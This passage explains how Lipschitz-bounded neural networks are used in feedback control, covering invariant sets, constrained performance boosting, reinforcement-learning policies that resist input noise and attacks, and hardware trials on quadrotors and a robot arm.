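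Even a small gain may give only a loose bound on a signal's peak, because the gain compares the total sizes of signals. For example, the uncontrolled plant has a gain of 2.5. A disturbance of 0.1 that lasts 10,000 steps has a total size of 10, so the gain guarantees only that the state stays below 25, although the state never exceeds 0.25.

To guarantee a position limit, the designer needs an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Lipschitz-bounded networks can help find one. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares several kinds of layer for this purpose. On a pendulum, the verified invariant region covered 73.75% of the state space with sandwich layers, 61.31% with orthogonal layers and 59.52% with spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. On a cart-pole, the region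 covered only about 5% with each of the three.

### Adding constraints to performance boosting

Clipping the learned control can keep the state inside an invariant set. For x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with |w| ≤ 0.1, clipping the control to |u| ≤ 0.4 keeps a state that starts between −1 and 1 in that range whatever the network outputs, because 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. If the true coefficient is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the state can reach 1.1, so the limit on |u| has to drop to 0.3.

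Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, develop this idea for plants described by a recurrent network with sigmoid-like activations. Their control is

u = ū + K(x − x̄) + u_b,

where x̄ and ū are the target state and its constant control. K is a matrix of feedback gains, and u_b is the output of a stable M, clipped to a box. Matrix inequalities give K and an ellipsoid around x̄ that is invariant for every allowed disturbance and every u_b in the box. Inside the ellipsoid, the inputs and outputs satisfy their limits.

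If the state starts in the ellipsoid, every stable M keeps the loop stable and within the constraints at all times, even if training stops early. Conversely, for any stable closed-loop behaviour that stays within the ellipsoid and the box, there is a stable M that reproduces it. A larger box lets M do more but can shrink the ellipsoid until it is too small to use.

The theorem assumes that the recurrent network describes the plant exactly, that the controller has access to the network's state, and that every disturbance lies in a known ellipsoid. Ravasio and colleagues note that the network's state may not correspond to anything measurable, in which case the controller needs an estimate of the state and has to allow for the estimation error. For a real plant, the disturbance ellipsoid also has to be large enough to cover the model error.

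The method was tested in simulation, with a REN as M, on a pH reactor with limits on the flow and the pH. All the control inputs shown stayed within their limits. Training with a cost function that penalized acidity more heavily reduced acidic deviations by 7.9% on average, compared with an ordinary tracking cost function.

### Lipschitz-bounded policies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often trains a controller, or policy, without a plant model. A Lipschitz bound on the policy doesn't guarantee a stable loop in that case, but it limits how much noise or an attack can change each action.

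Barbara, Wang and Manchester tested this in simulation in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024). Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright with a torque between −1 and 1. The best policy for this task switches abruptly between opposite torques, so a small measurement error can reverse the torque. A sandwich network with γ = 4 smoothed these switches and scored −157, almost as good as the unconstrained network's −153.

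Either a delay of 0.1 seconds or an attack of size 0.11 on its inputs stopped the unconstrained policy from holding the pendulum upright. The sandwich policy kept it upright in both cases, with minor oscillations under attack. With a Lipschitz bound of γ = 4, an attack of that size can change the network's output by at most 0.44. Lowering γ to 3 harmed performance, probably because the task needs some sharp switching.

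The second task was the video game Pong, with images as input. An ordinary convolutional network lost under very small amounts of noise or almost invisible attacks. Sandwich policies withstood much more, though a bound of γ = 5 was either too tight or needed longer training. With γ of 20 or less, neither spectral normalization nor AOL layers ever produced a winning policy.

### Tests on real robots

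Roboticists have used Lipschitz-limited networks for several years, mostly with spectral normalization. In *Neural Lander* (2018), Shi, Shi and colleagues used such a network to learn the aerodynamic forces on a quadrotor near the ground, and proved that a landing controller based on it was stable. In *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021), a Lipschitz network corrected the commands for a quadrotor balancing a pendulum. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses the method to try to prevent vibrations caused by rapid torque changes, and reports tests on a real robot.

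There is much less hardware evidence for RENs, which have been tested in at least two trials, on a quadrotor flown by Pries and Ryll and on a robot arm in *BoBDeLaN*. Of the two, only the quadrotor used a REN as a Youla parameter, and its stability proof assumes an exact model. The other Youla-REN and performance-boosting results described here come from simulations.

In *BoBDeLaN*, the REN takes recent joint positions, velocities and torque errors and outputs ten numbers, called the context, that describe the current load. A learned model of the arm's dynamics uses the context to predict torques, and model predictive control plans the motion, so the REN does not compute the control itself. The REN has a Lipschitz bound of 0.5, and a low-pass filter processes its input. With the filter set to 2 Hz, a 10 Hz disturbance reaches the REN at about 4% of its strength.

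The Franka Panda arm picked up dumbbells of 3 kg and 2 kg. The table compares the REN with an LSTM used with the same filter. Results are percentages of the values for predictive control without a learned model.

| Measure | REN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Position error | 78% | 45% |
| Velocity error | 88% | 149% |
| Torque prediction error | 33% | 62% |
| Acceleration | about 140% | about 290% |
| Velocity error with injected disturbances | 116% | 665% |

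The LSTM followed the desired positions more closely when its inputs were undisturbed, but the REN gave smoother motion and handled injected 5 Hz and 10 Hz signals far better. The guarantee limits how much a measurement error can change the context. Extending it to the predicted torques requires a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics model, which the team estimated only at sampled points. *BoBDeLaN* states that the result does not establish closed-loop stability or tracking.
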